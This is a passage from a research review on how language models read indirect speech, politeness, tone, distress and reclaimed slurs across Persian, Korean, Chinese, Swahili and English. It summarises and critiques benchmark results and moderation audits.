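The researchers tried three ways of teaching Llama 3 taarof. The first was to put 12 example replies in the prompt. The second was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate suitable replies. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model gets a suitable and an unsuitable reply to the same scenario and learns to make the suitable one more likely relative to the unsuitable one. They kept 105 scenarios for testing and made sure that variants of the same scenario were not divided between the training and test sets. By the paper's percentages, 78 of the 105 called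 for taarof and 27 did not.

| Method | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6 | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 77.8 |
| DPO | 79.5 | 70.4 |

DPO brought the model close to the native speakers' 81.8 percent. The model also improved slightly where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything, though the improvement was only two scenarios out of 27.

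Supervised fine-tuning produced only one more suitable reply across the 78 scenarios than putting examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model scored 93.5 percent on the scenarios it had trained on, so it seems to have learned those answers better than the norm behind them. DPO may have worked better because its training included unsuitable replies as examples of what not to say. Most of Llama 3's original mistakes were polite, natural replies, which the model was unlikely to avoid until training marked them as wrong.

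These results probably overstate how well both kinds of training work. GPT-4 wrote many of the scenarios and some of the replies used in training, and also judged the results. The test scenarios also came from the same 30 types of taarof as the training scenarios. Even so, both trained models missed subtler cases. When a boss invited the team out for sushi, an employee with a seafood allergy should have kept quiet about it at first, but the fine-tuned model promised to find a restaurant without seafood.

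The benchmark's main limitation as a test of how models read messages is that most of it tests writing. The model has to begin a taarof exchange in 43.9 percent of cases and return one in 30.6 percent. Only the remaining 25.5 percent test whether it recognises taarof and responds to it, and the judge sees only the reply. A model might understand that the driver doesn't mean his offer but still thank him for it because its developers trained it to be agreeable, while another might insist on paying without understanding why. To find out whether models understand the offer, researchers would have to ask them what the driver meant.

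### Korean remarks with two meanings

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked that kind of question in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*. Their 240 items form 120 pairs, each with the same sentence in two situations. For example, "It's nice outside" is information when a husband is answering his wife's question about the weather as she gets ready to go out, but a suggestion when she says it to a husband who has spent the weekend on the sofa. Twelve models and 52 young Korean adults chose the speaker's intention from four options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and four of the models.

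| | Direct use | Indirect use |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 84.7 | 58.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 87.5 | 45.8 |
| Solar 10.7B | 84.4 | 45.6 |

Seven of the twelve models, all now old, scored higher than people on the direct uses, but none did on the indirect ones. This would be expected if the models usually interpreted remarks as direct. Claude 3 Opus was the exception. Its pattern was much like that of the human participants, though it scored lower than they did on both uses.

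Both people and models found indirect requests harder than indirect promises or expressions of feeling, especially when the sentence stated a plain fact. In one item, a restaurant employee tells people waiting outside, "It's sold out". The researchers read this as a suggestion to go somewhere else, but all 52 participants and all 12 models took it as information. Since no Korean participant chose the researchers' answer, the models shouldn't lose credit for missing it. When the speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised a request.

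*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 57 Korean and 45 English items, each with a picture of the situation, and sorted the requests by how indirect they were. "Can you open the window?" is a conventional request, "I wish we had some fresh air" is a strong hint, and "The air feels stuffy" is a mild one. Gemini 3 got 93 percent right in English and 88 percent in Korean. GPT-5.2 got 82 percent in English and 78 percent in Korean, and HyperCLOVA, a Korean model, got 78 percent in English and 79 percent in Korean. The smaller open models scored between 25 and 52 percent in Korean.

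For the three commercial models together, accuracy in Korean fell from 100 percent on conventional requests to 84 percent on strong hints and 75 percent on mild ones. In English, the corresponding figures were 91, 98 and 64 percent. HyperCLOVA had no real advantage on the mildest Korean hints, scoring 76 percent while the two multilingual commercial models averaged 75, although Kim and colleagues argue that training on Korean makes models more robust as hints get weaker.

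The pictures also mattered less than the researchers intended. When they replaced the pictures with ones from other items, Gemini 3 still got 80 percent right in English and 81 percent in Korean. It could apparently get most of the answers from the words and options alone, perhaps by picking the option that sounded most like a request. No people took the test, so we can't tell from it how close the models are to human readers.

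### Chinese politeness that isn't polite

Zhang and colleagues gave six models 100 short Chinese dialogues and asked whether each was polite, impolite or mock polite. About 60 came from sources such as television dramas and interviews, and language models wrote the rest. With only basic instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao each got 86 percent right, while Kimi K2 scored 82 percent, GPT-5.1 81 percent, Qwen Turbo 78 percent and Qwen Max 72 percent.

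Kimi was good at spotting open rudeness, but it mistook mock politeness for real politeness in what seem to be 8 to 10 of the 100 dialogues. It made this mistake less often when the prompt defined the three categories and mentioned the mismatch. Definitions also raised Doubao's score to 91 percent. Examples alone were less reliable, and one example per category lowered GPT-5.1's score from 81 to 70 percent.

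Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models outperform American ones at this task. However, GPT-5.1 was the only American model, and it beat both Qwen models when given basic instructions. A five-point gap is also only five dialogues. This study has no human scores either.

### Where models now match people

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) provide the best comparison between recent models and people in *PILAPS*, a set of 943 multiple-choice items in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), which introduces a similar test for Slovene, warns that machine translation makes tests of non-literal language unreliable. For most of the Chinese items in *PILAPS*, language models adapted the names, idioms and references, and people then checked and revised the results.

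On short scenarios written to test indirect speech, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97 percent in English and 100 percent in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93 and 98. The hardest items use longer dialogue from two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. In one, Mark says he is ready to go home, Tom says he has just arrived, and Mark answers "Good, perfect timing." The reader has to infer that Mark wants Tom to drive him home. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the sitcom items. In the table, "implied meaning" covers replies like Mark's.

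| | English: humour | English: irony | English: implied meaning | Chinese: humour | Chinese: irony | Chinese: implied meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 41.7 | 85.0 | 51.7 |
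| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 23.3 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the native speakers in five of the six columns and came within a point of them in the other. This is strong evidence that a recent model can interpret indirect language in two major languages about as well as people do when it has the dialogue and a list of options. Its lead may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers told participants to go with their first impression. The model might also remember the answers from scripts online, since the researchers changed the characters' names but kept each joke's original punchline as the correct ending.

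The other models did much worse on these dialogues than on the short scenarios, so a high score on tidy examples doesn't guarantee that a model can follow a real conversation. Models also have far more text to learn from in English and Mandarin than in most other languages.

### Is the default Western?

Many researchers describe the failures of language models outside English as a Western bias. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines this bias as a tendency to fall back on Western values, norms and practices when a prompt doesn't specify a culture, or even when it specifies a non-Western one. Sadr and colleagues also interpret their results as a bias towards Western-style directness.

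But a model that took words literally in every culture would get similar scores on taarof. It would accept the taxi driver's offer whatever manners it had learned, and it would do well where directness is right. Separating the two explanations requires looking at how models handle indirect speech in English, where a Western default should help them.

When Cao and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type, literal interpretations made up 79 percent of the errors on the short scenarios in English and 66 percent in Chinese. They were the most common error in 31 of the 32 combinations of model, language and type of text, so the models from Chinese companies made them too. Solar, which comes from a Korean company, missed more than half of the indirect uses in Korean. A Western default can't easily explain why a model would misread English hints, or why Kimi would take Chinese mock politeness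 literally. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, since the literal option tends to share words with the message and so looks like a good match.

A model's home language did matter in other ways. The four models that Cao and colleagues class as English-origin averaged 66 percent in English and 56 percent in Chinese, while the four Chinese-origin models averaged 67 percent in English and 71 percent in Chinese. But three of the four English-origin models belong to the Llama family, whose training data was only about 8 percent multilingual. The fourth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 93 percent in both languages. The gap therefore seems to reflect a shortage of Chinese training text in one family of models more than a Western outlook.

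Literal reading can't explain all the taarof results either. The driver's offer has the same literal meaning in Persian and English, yet the models did far better in Persian. In other scenarios, the literal reading is correct. When a grandfather asks what his grandson thinks of a holiday destination, he is asking a real question, but the grandson should hold back his opinion at first. A model can understand the question and still not know that norm. In these cases, the models were defaulting to some set of manners that Persian text could partly override. Those manners could be Western, or they could come from developers training chat assistants to thank people and answer directly.

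Other research suggests that models have several defaults. When Miao and colleagues gave models no clues about a user's background, they mostly declined to guess a country. When they did guess, they most often chose the United States, but they answered questions about measurements in metric units, which Americans mostly don't use. Their interpretations of words like "morning" and "few" were sometimes closer to those of the country where the model was developed. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared metaphors that models wrote with and without a named culture. For time, death and freedom, the metaphors written without one were closer to the American versions in some comparisons, but they weren't consistently closest to any one culture's.

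A model that treats every language alike can also seem to have a Western default when it doesn't. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) asked people and models to interpret words like "this" and "that". In one condition, 81.5 percent of English speakers chose the same interpretation, while Chinese speakers split 52 to 44.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices differed by no more than 6 percentage points between the two languages. A researcher who tested it only in Chinese might have mistaken its failure to adjust to either language for a Western default.

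Literal interpretation is therefore the better-supported explanation for how models misread messages, while the Western default has more support as an explanation for how they reply in English. If literal reading is the problem, telling a model to think about what the writer believes and wants before it answers should help. Cao and colleagues tested this instruction and found that it reduced the share of literal errors and raised Llama 3.3 70B's average from 66.8 to 70.6 percent in English and from 54.3 to 60.8 percent in Chinese. But models sometimes rejected the literal meaning and then chose the wrong hidden one. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rarely needed the help, did slightly worse with the instruction.

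## Tone and feeling in group chats

Someone in a group chat asks a friend how she is, and she answers "sawa tu", Swahili for "just okay". She may be content, but the phrase can also signal quiet frustration or withdrawal, as Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*. An annotator who has to choose between "positive", "negative" and "neutral" might choose "neutral" in either case.

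What a sender feels, what her message expresses to people who share her conventions, and the label on it can all differ. If she is miserable but hides it well, even her best friend will miss it. If her friends can tell from the message that she is fed up, "neutral" is a poor label. Communities also have their own rules about which feelings to show and when. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) cites research in which Western cultures placed more value on excitement and East Asian cultures on calm, so a reserved message can come from a very happy person.

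A Kenyan survey shows how little a short text may reveal about its writer's feelings. Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi (2025), in *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, collected 2,170 written answers in Swahili from people who also completed health questionnaires. One question asked what worried them most about visiting a doctor. The best model's estimates of their anxiety correlated at only 0.20 with their questionnaire scores. A respondent who scored 0.95 out of 1 for anxiety wrote about the cost of treatment and not knowing what illness the doctor would find. Another, who scored 0.31, described nearly the same two worries.

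The models were probably part of the problem too. In an earlier English version of this task, a model picked the more anxious of two people 72 percent of the time. The best Swahili result was 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### When almost every message is neutral

In *Beyond Metrics*, Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on messages from two WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi's informal settlements. A medical facilitator moderated the groups, and the researchers hoped a model could help by flagging negative messages. The members wrote in English, Swahili, Sheng and mixtures of these, which made the messages harder for most models. All seven models are now several generations old.

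The researchers kept 3,719 messages of three words or more. Annotators had labelled 3,501 of them neutral, 137 negative and 80 positive, which adds up to one fewer than the total. Greetings, small talk and factual advice counted as neutral, and a message counted as positive only if the writer felt strongly.

A program that labeled every message "neutral" would score very well on these messages, with a weighted F1 of about 0.91, but it would never flag a message for the facilitator. For neutral messages, its recall would be 1 and its precision 3,501 ÷ 3,718, or 0.942, giving an F1 of 0.970. Its F1 would be zero for the other two categories, but they make up less than 6 percent of the messages, so the weighted F1 would be 0.970 × 0.942.

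A model could be far more useful than a program that labels every message neutral and still score lower. Suppose a model found 100 of the 137 negative messages, wrongly flagged 250 neutral ones, and labeled everything else neutral. Its weighted F1 would be 0.906, compared with 0.913 for the program. The facilitator would surely prefer the model, because she could find most of the negative messages by reading 350 messages instead of 3,719.

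Ochieng and colleagues ranked the models by weighted F1, with Mistral 7B first, GPT-4 close behind and Llama 2 70B last. Mistral was best at neutral messages, while GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were best at negative ones. But negative messages carry less than 4 percent of the weight, so a model that went from finding none of them to labelling them perfectly would directly gain less than 0.04. The ranking mostly reflects how reliably a model recognised neutral messages, and the facilitator didn't need help with those.

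The weighting also favours English. Only 24 of the 1,381 messages written entirely in English were negative, compared with 32 of the 302 written entirely in Swahili. A model that read English well and Swahili badly would lose little on the overall score but miss many of the negative messages.

### Right labels for wrong reasons

The researchers asked each model to explain its label, and the first author, who knows the languages, checked the explanations for 261 messages. One message was "Kama hauko shule shindaapo", which means "If you are not in school stay there". The annotators labelled it negative because it is a put-down, telling someone who isn't in school to keep out of the discussion. The table shows how the seven models interpreted it.

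| Model | What the model took it to mean | Label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | If you are not in school, stay there | Neutral |
| GPT-4 Turbo | If you are not at school, stay where you are | Neutral |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | A negative feeling about not being in school | Negative |
| Llama 2 70B | School is closed | Negative |
| Gemma 7B | You are not going to school today | Negative |
| Mistral 7B | If school had not closed | Neutral |
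| Mixtral 8x7B | If you hadn't gone to school, you would have passed | Neutral |

None of the seven models recognised the message as a put-down. The two GPT-4 models translated it correctly but interpreted it as neutral advice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemma were marked correct for labelling it "negative", but they misinterpreted it as the writer's unhappiness about missing school.

The researchers gave the models only this message, so part of the difficulty may be missing context. In their later study, Ochieng and colleagues list the phrase among those people can read differently depending on the situation, though they say it is often dismissive. The researchers also didn't ask GPT-4 separately whether young people in Nairobi use the phrase to shut others out, so it's unclear whether the model lacked this information or had it and didn't use it.

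A model can also misread a message and still label it correctly by luck. All seven models correctly labelled "Hi guys meeting yetu imekuewaje" as neutral, but only the GPT-4 models interpreted it as a question about how the meeting went. Mixtral interpreted it as an invitation to a meeting. This mistake would not affect a count of negative messages, but a summary for the facilitator would describe a past meeting as upcoming.

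(A model's explanation may not describe how it actually chose the label. But a false translation is still a bad sign if the organisation also wants translations or summaries.)

All seven models also mislabelled a message in plain English as positive. It began "Send to everyone you love", listed several kinds of love, and ended "You are lovable if you get FIVE sent back to you!" The annotators called it neutral because it was a chain message, which people copy and forward. None of the models mentioned that it was a chain message.

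The instructions defined a positive message by what the speaker feels, so the annotators had the better answer. The sender of a forwarded greeting didn't write it and may have forwarded it out of habit. The models' answer would be easy to defend if the label described the words instead, since they are affectionate. But a model that counted every forwarded greeting as joy would mislead an organisation that wanted to know the mood of the group.

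### New labels for the same chats

For the 2025 study, two Kenyans in their early twenties labelled 6,197 messages from the same groups. The researchers divided the messages into two sets and made a third by rewriting some of them.

| Test set | Messages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6,121 | Both annotators agreed: 4,574 neutral, 1,196 positive, 351 negative |
| Ambiguous | 76 | The annotators disagreed |
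| Synthetic | 1,547 | The positive and negative Gold messages, rewritten to reverse their sentiment |

The share of positive messages rose from 2 percent in the first study to almost 20 percent in the second. Some of the increase probably comes from very short messages such as "Hahaha", which the first study left out. The second study also changed the definition, so annotators could label a message positive if it expressed joy, support, pride or optimism. Both studies used the same chats, so the increase doesn't show that the groups became happier.

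The annotators disagreed on only 1.2 percent of messages, which seems very low for such informal writing. They met regularly to discuss difficult cases, so they may have settled many disagreements before the final count. The remaining disagreements show why choosing a label can be hard. When someone wrote "Yes I eat too much iz it normal", one annotator saw worry and the other saw a simple question. Another message, "Hello, guys yani mko tu na mmenyamaza??", asks why people are online but silent. The annotators disagreed about whether its writer was disappointed or curious.

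A facilitator can't tell from either label what to do. The negative messages in the two studies include "nimeboeka", meaning "I'm bored", and a message from someone whose chest hurt from coughing. Flagging negative messages would put both in the same queue and might miss the question about eating too much.

The researchers gave seven models a few labelled examples before testing them. This time they averaged F1 over the three categories without weighting, so always answering "neutral" would score only 0.29 on the Gold set. They also had two people and GPT-4 rate a sample of the explanations, answering yes or no on four criteria. The table shows the share of explanations that passed on two of these criteria. The paper doesn't say whether the figures come from the people, GPT-4 or both, and GPT-4 generally rated more generously than the people did.

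| Model | Average F1 on Gold messages | Explanation faithful to the message | Explanation fits the context and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Mistral tied for the best labels but gave the worst explanations, more than a third of which were unfaithful to the message. Gemma 3 did about as well as the GPT-4 models on both labels and explanations, so the gap isn't simply between OpenAI's models and everyone else's. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations got perfect ratings on the Ambiguous set, where people couldn't agree on the label. Those ratings show that the explanations were plausible, but not that they captured what the writer meant.

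The F1 scores need caution because they appear inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo reportedly scored 0.98 on positive messages, 0.92 on negative and 0.75 on neutral. Over the full Gold set, a neutral score of 0.75 would mean about 1,800 errors. Each of those errors would also lower the positive or negative score, but those two scores are consistent with little more than 100 errors. The researchers may have scored each category's messages separately, in which case the figures wouldn't count false alarms. A facilitator therefore can't use these scores to tell how many harmless messages such a model would flag.

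### Messages with the sentiment reversed

To test whether models respond to a change in feeling, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the positive and negative messages to express the opposite feeling. For example, "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") can become "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea"). GPT-4 wrote three versions of each message and then chose the best.

The main score is a model's F1 multiplied by the share of messages for which the model returned a valid label. Several models scored far lower on the rewrites than on the originals.

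| Model | Score on originals | Score on rewrites | Share of rewrites answered | F1 on the rewrites answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.97 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 99.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 47.4% | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.35 | 37.6% | 0.93 |

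Gemma's and Mistral's scores on the rewrites fell by about half, almost entirely because of missing answers. They did as well as the GPT-4 models on the rewrites they answered, though the messages they skipped may have been harder. A missing label doesn't show that a model misunderstood the tone, but it still matters to a service that needs an answer for every message.

Ochieng and colleagues take the missing answers as a sign that subtle changes in wording disrupt these models. However, three models from different developers each answered at least 96 percent of the original messages, and their answer rates on the rewrites fell to almost exactly the same level. A technical fault that affected all three would explain this better than the changes in wording, which would be unlikely to disrupt each model equally.

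Phi-4 is the only model whose score fell mainly because it gave wrong answers. It had particular trouble with messages that GPT-4 had changed from negative to positive. Its average reported confidence on the rewrites was 4.7 out of 5, higher than either GPT-4 model's, so its confidence would not have helped identify its mistakes.

The GPT-4 models had an advantage because GPT-4 wrote and selected the rewrites. It was likely to select versions whose sentiment it could classify easily, and another GPT-4 model could probably classify the same versions easily. When six people checked a sample of 50, they judged the sentiment clearly reversed in only 79 percent and the message natural in 68 percent. If those figures hold for the whole set, a score of 0.98 shows that the GPT-4 models' answers matched the intended sentiment more often than people's judgments did.

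The rewrites also removed much of what made the originals difficult. GPT-4 often replaced local shorthand with standard Swahili or English, and it tended to exaggerate when it made a message negative, turning "Hahaha" into "This is not funny at all." It misunderstood "but kulinice", mixed Swahili and English for "but it was nice", and rewrote it as "but kulinice was disappointing". Recognising the feeling in such blunt sentences is much easier than noticing resignation in "sawa tu", so the test is a poor measure of how well models recognise tone.

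### Smiles that aren't friendly

An emoji can make the tone of a message clearer, but only for readers who use it the same way. In the Nairobi chats, one person teased someone in a Sheng message with laughing emojis. One annotator labelled the message negative because of the ridicule, and the other labelled it positive because of the laughter.

On the Chinese app WeChat, the same smiley emoji can be warm or sarcastic depending on the sender's age. In *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm*, Shi (2026) asked 29 people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they associated various emojis with joy, praise and sarcasm.

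| Emoji | Joy: ages 18–25 | Joy: over 40 | Sarcasm: ages 18–25 | Sarcasm: over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 2.05 | 4.63 | 4.29 | 1.25 |
| Bye | 2.14 | 4.75 | 3.86 | 1.25 |
| Yeah! | 4.24 | 4.75 | 1.48 | 1.75 |

If a teacher writes "You're doing a great job" and adds the Smile emoji, a student may read the praise as mockery. The older participants were also more confident that they understood emojis, so they would be unlikely to suspect a misunderstanding. There were only eight older participants, but the difference between age groups is too large to dismiss. To interpret such a message, a model must account for both how each age group uses the emoji and the sender's approximate age.

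*Irony in Emojis* (Zheng, Lyu and Luo, 2025) compared GPT-4o's irony ratings for 82 emojis from the social network Weibo with those of Chinese readers. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.21 out of 5, the readers' average was 1.73, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.28.

The two ratings measure different things, though. The readers rated how ironic whole posts were, and each emoji got the average rating of the posts that contained it. GPT-4o rated how likely it would be to use each emoji when trying to be ironic. A winking face could be the obvious choice for someone who wants to be ironic even if 95 percent of the posts that contain it are sincere. GPT-4o's higher ratings therefore don't prove that it interprets emojis as ironic where Chinese readers don't.

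When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to imagine an older user, its irony ratings fell. This fits the generational difference on WeChat and suggests that GPT-4o had learned something about it, but the researchers had no human ratings by age for comparison. Other emoji tests measure different skills. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026), for example, tests whether models can work out which English or Chinese idiom a row of emojis stands for. A model could solve such puzzles well and still mistake a sarcastic smile emoji for a friendly one.

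### Signs of depression

Misreading tone matters most when the writer is in distress. One member of the Nairobi groups wrote, "My friends it was heard to take drugs bt i just take heart". "Heard" here means "hard", and Ochieng and colleagues explain that "take heart" is a common way to express resilience in African English. A single positive or negative label would leave out either the trouble with the medicine or the writer's determination, and the facilitator would want to know about both.

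Psychiatrists use the term "idioms of distress" for a community's habitual ways of expressing suffering. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025) gives the example of Nepali expressions for distress of the "heart-mind", which don't correspond well to Western ideas of depression. Distress may also appear as physical complaints or as trouble with family and other relationships, according to research cited in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026). A model that checks only for sadness and hopelessness could miss distress in a person who writes about physical complaints instead.

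Signs of depression can differ even between people who share a language and a country. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White, who had completed a standard depression questionnaire. The researchers matched the two groups by age and gender. Among White participants, those with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often and wrote more about worthlessness and not belonging. The researchers found neither pattern among Black participants.

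They then trained models to predict depression from the posts. The predictions of a model trained on White participants' posts correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.39 for other White participants, but only 0.13 for Black participants. The correlation for Black participants was still 0.13 when the model was trained on other Black participants' posts. A shortage of Black writers in the training data therefore can't fully explain the gap, although each model was trained on posts from only a few hundred people.

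Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure. De Freitas (2024) replies in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that Facebook is a very public place. People who expect prejudice may save such feelings for private conversations, he argues, and newer models may understand them better than the study's older software, which relied on word counts and a small language model. He is right that the results don't show how Black Americans write to their friends, but they do show that a sign of depression in one community may not indicate it in another.

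De Freitas also reports from his own earlier research that many algorithm-based apps respond more appropriately to explicit statements of a mental health problem ("I want to cut myself") than to vague ones ("I just want to suffer"). If a community discourages people from speaking openly about suicide, its members will more often write the vague messages that these apps handle worse.

### How models rate distress

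*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Insiders and outsiders, all living in the United States, rated each post's distress as none, mild, or at least moderate. The researchers told the insiders which forum a post came from but gave the outsiders only the text. They combined the insiders' ratings into one label per post and compared the other ratings with that label.

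| Reader | Rated distress higher than insiders | Rated distress lower than insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders (people) | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10% | 34% |

Outsiders rated distress too high about as often as too low, so unfamiliarity with a community doesn't explain why most of the models rated it too high. The smaller models' explanations often relied on an emotional phrase and ignored the story around it, or assumed without evidence that the writer was struggling to cope. GPT-5's ratings appear balanced overall, but they were also too high when insiders saw little or no distress. Claude Opus 4 instead rated distress too low. A service that switched from Gemini to Claude would have had fewer false alarms but missed more people who, according to insiders,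 were in serious distress. The companies have since released newer models, which may make different errors.

"Too high" here means higher than insiders thought, since nobody measured how the writers felt. Insiders may also all tend to play down distress. In a random sample of the veterans' posts, outsiders thought the writer was seeking support 86 percent of the time, and veterans 63 percent. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Veterans may be better at recognising when another veteran is only describing a hard time, or they may be so used to self-reliance that they miss a request for help.

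The researchers also told the smaller models which community a post came from and asked them to adopt its perspective, with and without examples. This reduced the share of posts that the models rated too high in all six forums, but it increased the share they rated too low. In the women's forum, that share rose from 8 to 17 percent. In the men's forum, the models made more errors in total. A service that named the community in its prompt could therefore have fewer false alarms but overlook more of the women whom other women thought were struggling.

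## Insults, threats and jokes among insiders

If Priya gives away the ending of a film, her friend Leo may text her "I'm going to kill you", and Priya will laugh. If a stranger sent her the same words, she might call the police. She can only tell the joke from the threat by who sent the message and what happened before it.

Friends can use insults to show affection. When Leo calls Priya an idiot for missing her train again, both know that he likes her, and the insult shows how sure they are of that. A stranger who called her an idiot would have no shared history with her to make the word friendly.

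A reclaimed slur is a word that outsiders have used to demean a group and that some of its members now use with pride or affection. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, distinguish two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members present the word as an acceptable name for the group, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, they use it with each other as a sign of camaraderie but still treat it as unacceptable as a general name for the group, as with the n-word.

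A coded insult looks harmless to outsiders, but people in a particular community recognise it as abuse. In northern Nigeria, "aboki" means "friend", but *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can be an insult in the south. A moderator who looks the word up will find "friend" and may see nothing wrong.

A message can be abusive without containing any special word. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". A girl's older brother might write this while planning a surprise present, but an unknown adult who writes it to a 13-year-old girl may be grooming her.

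### Silencing harmless speech and missing abuse

If a platform deletes everything its moderation system flags, silencing harmless speech lowers the system's precision, and missing real abuse lowers its recall. Platforms often adjust the system's threshold to reduce one error while accepting more of the other.

One community can suffer both errors at once. Suppose members of a group send each other 80 friendly messages containing a reclaimed slur, while outsiders send them 20 insults in polite words. A system that filters for the slur deletes all 80 friendly messages and none of the insults. Changing the threshold won't help, because the presence of the slur doesn't show whether a message is hostile.

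Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors usually occur because systems judge messages by their vocabulary instead of by what the writer is doing. They cite research in which models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. But they acknowledge that most evidence of silencing comes from varieties of English, and most evidence of missed abuse comes from languages with little training data. The claim that the same people suffer both is largely an inference, which they went on to test.

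### How far insiders agree about reclaimed slurs

The obvious way to check a moderation system is to compare its decisions with the judgment of the community concerned. Chance and colleagues tried to collect such judgments for 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the slur against gay men) and the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, and six to nine people labelled the posts for each slur.

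The table shows how much these annotators agreed. Krippendorff's alpha can be read like kappa, but it also works with more than two annotators and with missing answers.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is an insider, what kind of reclamation is this, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Should a system report the post if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
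| Should it report the post if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

These are very low figures. Even when the researchers merged the two kinds of reclamation, all the annotators gave the same answer for only 11 to 13 percent of posts. (Six people tossing coins would all get the same result about 3 percent of the time.)

Chance and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence that communities aren't uniform, and their interviews with seven annotators, who had grown up with these words in different ways, support this. But some of the disagreement must come from missing context, since the annotators saw only the text of each post. When a post said that some women "want a lemonade moment so bad", one annotator connected it with Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense. The annotators also had to imagine that an insider had written some posts, even though they couldn't picture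 an insider writing them.

The annotators came from networks for people who work in AI, and the researchers don't claim that they represent their communities.

### The November 2026 audit

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited eight systems on the same 300 posts. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. The other four were general-purpose models from the same families: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B. Chance and Chang also included Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that many platforms have used and is now closing down. They compared each system's answers, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the annotators' majority vote.

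Agreement between the systems and the annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. It was highest for the b-word and below zero for nearly every system on the n-word. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate, and only after the researchers gave them definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

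Models built for moderation did not perform consistently better or worse than the others. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than WildLlama, and the two Meta systems performed almost the same.

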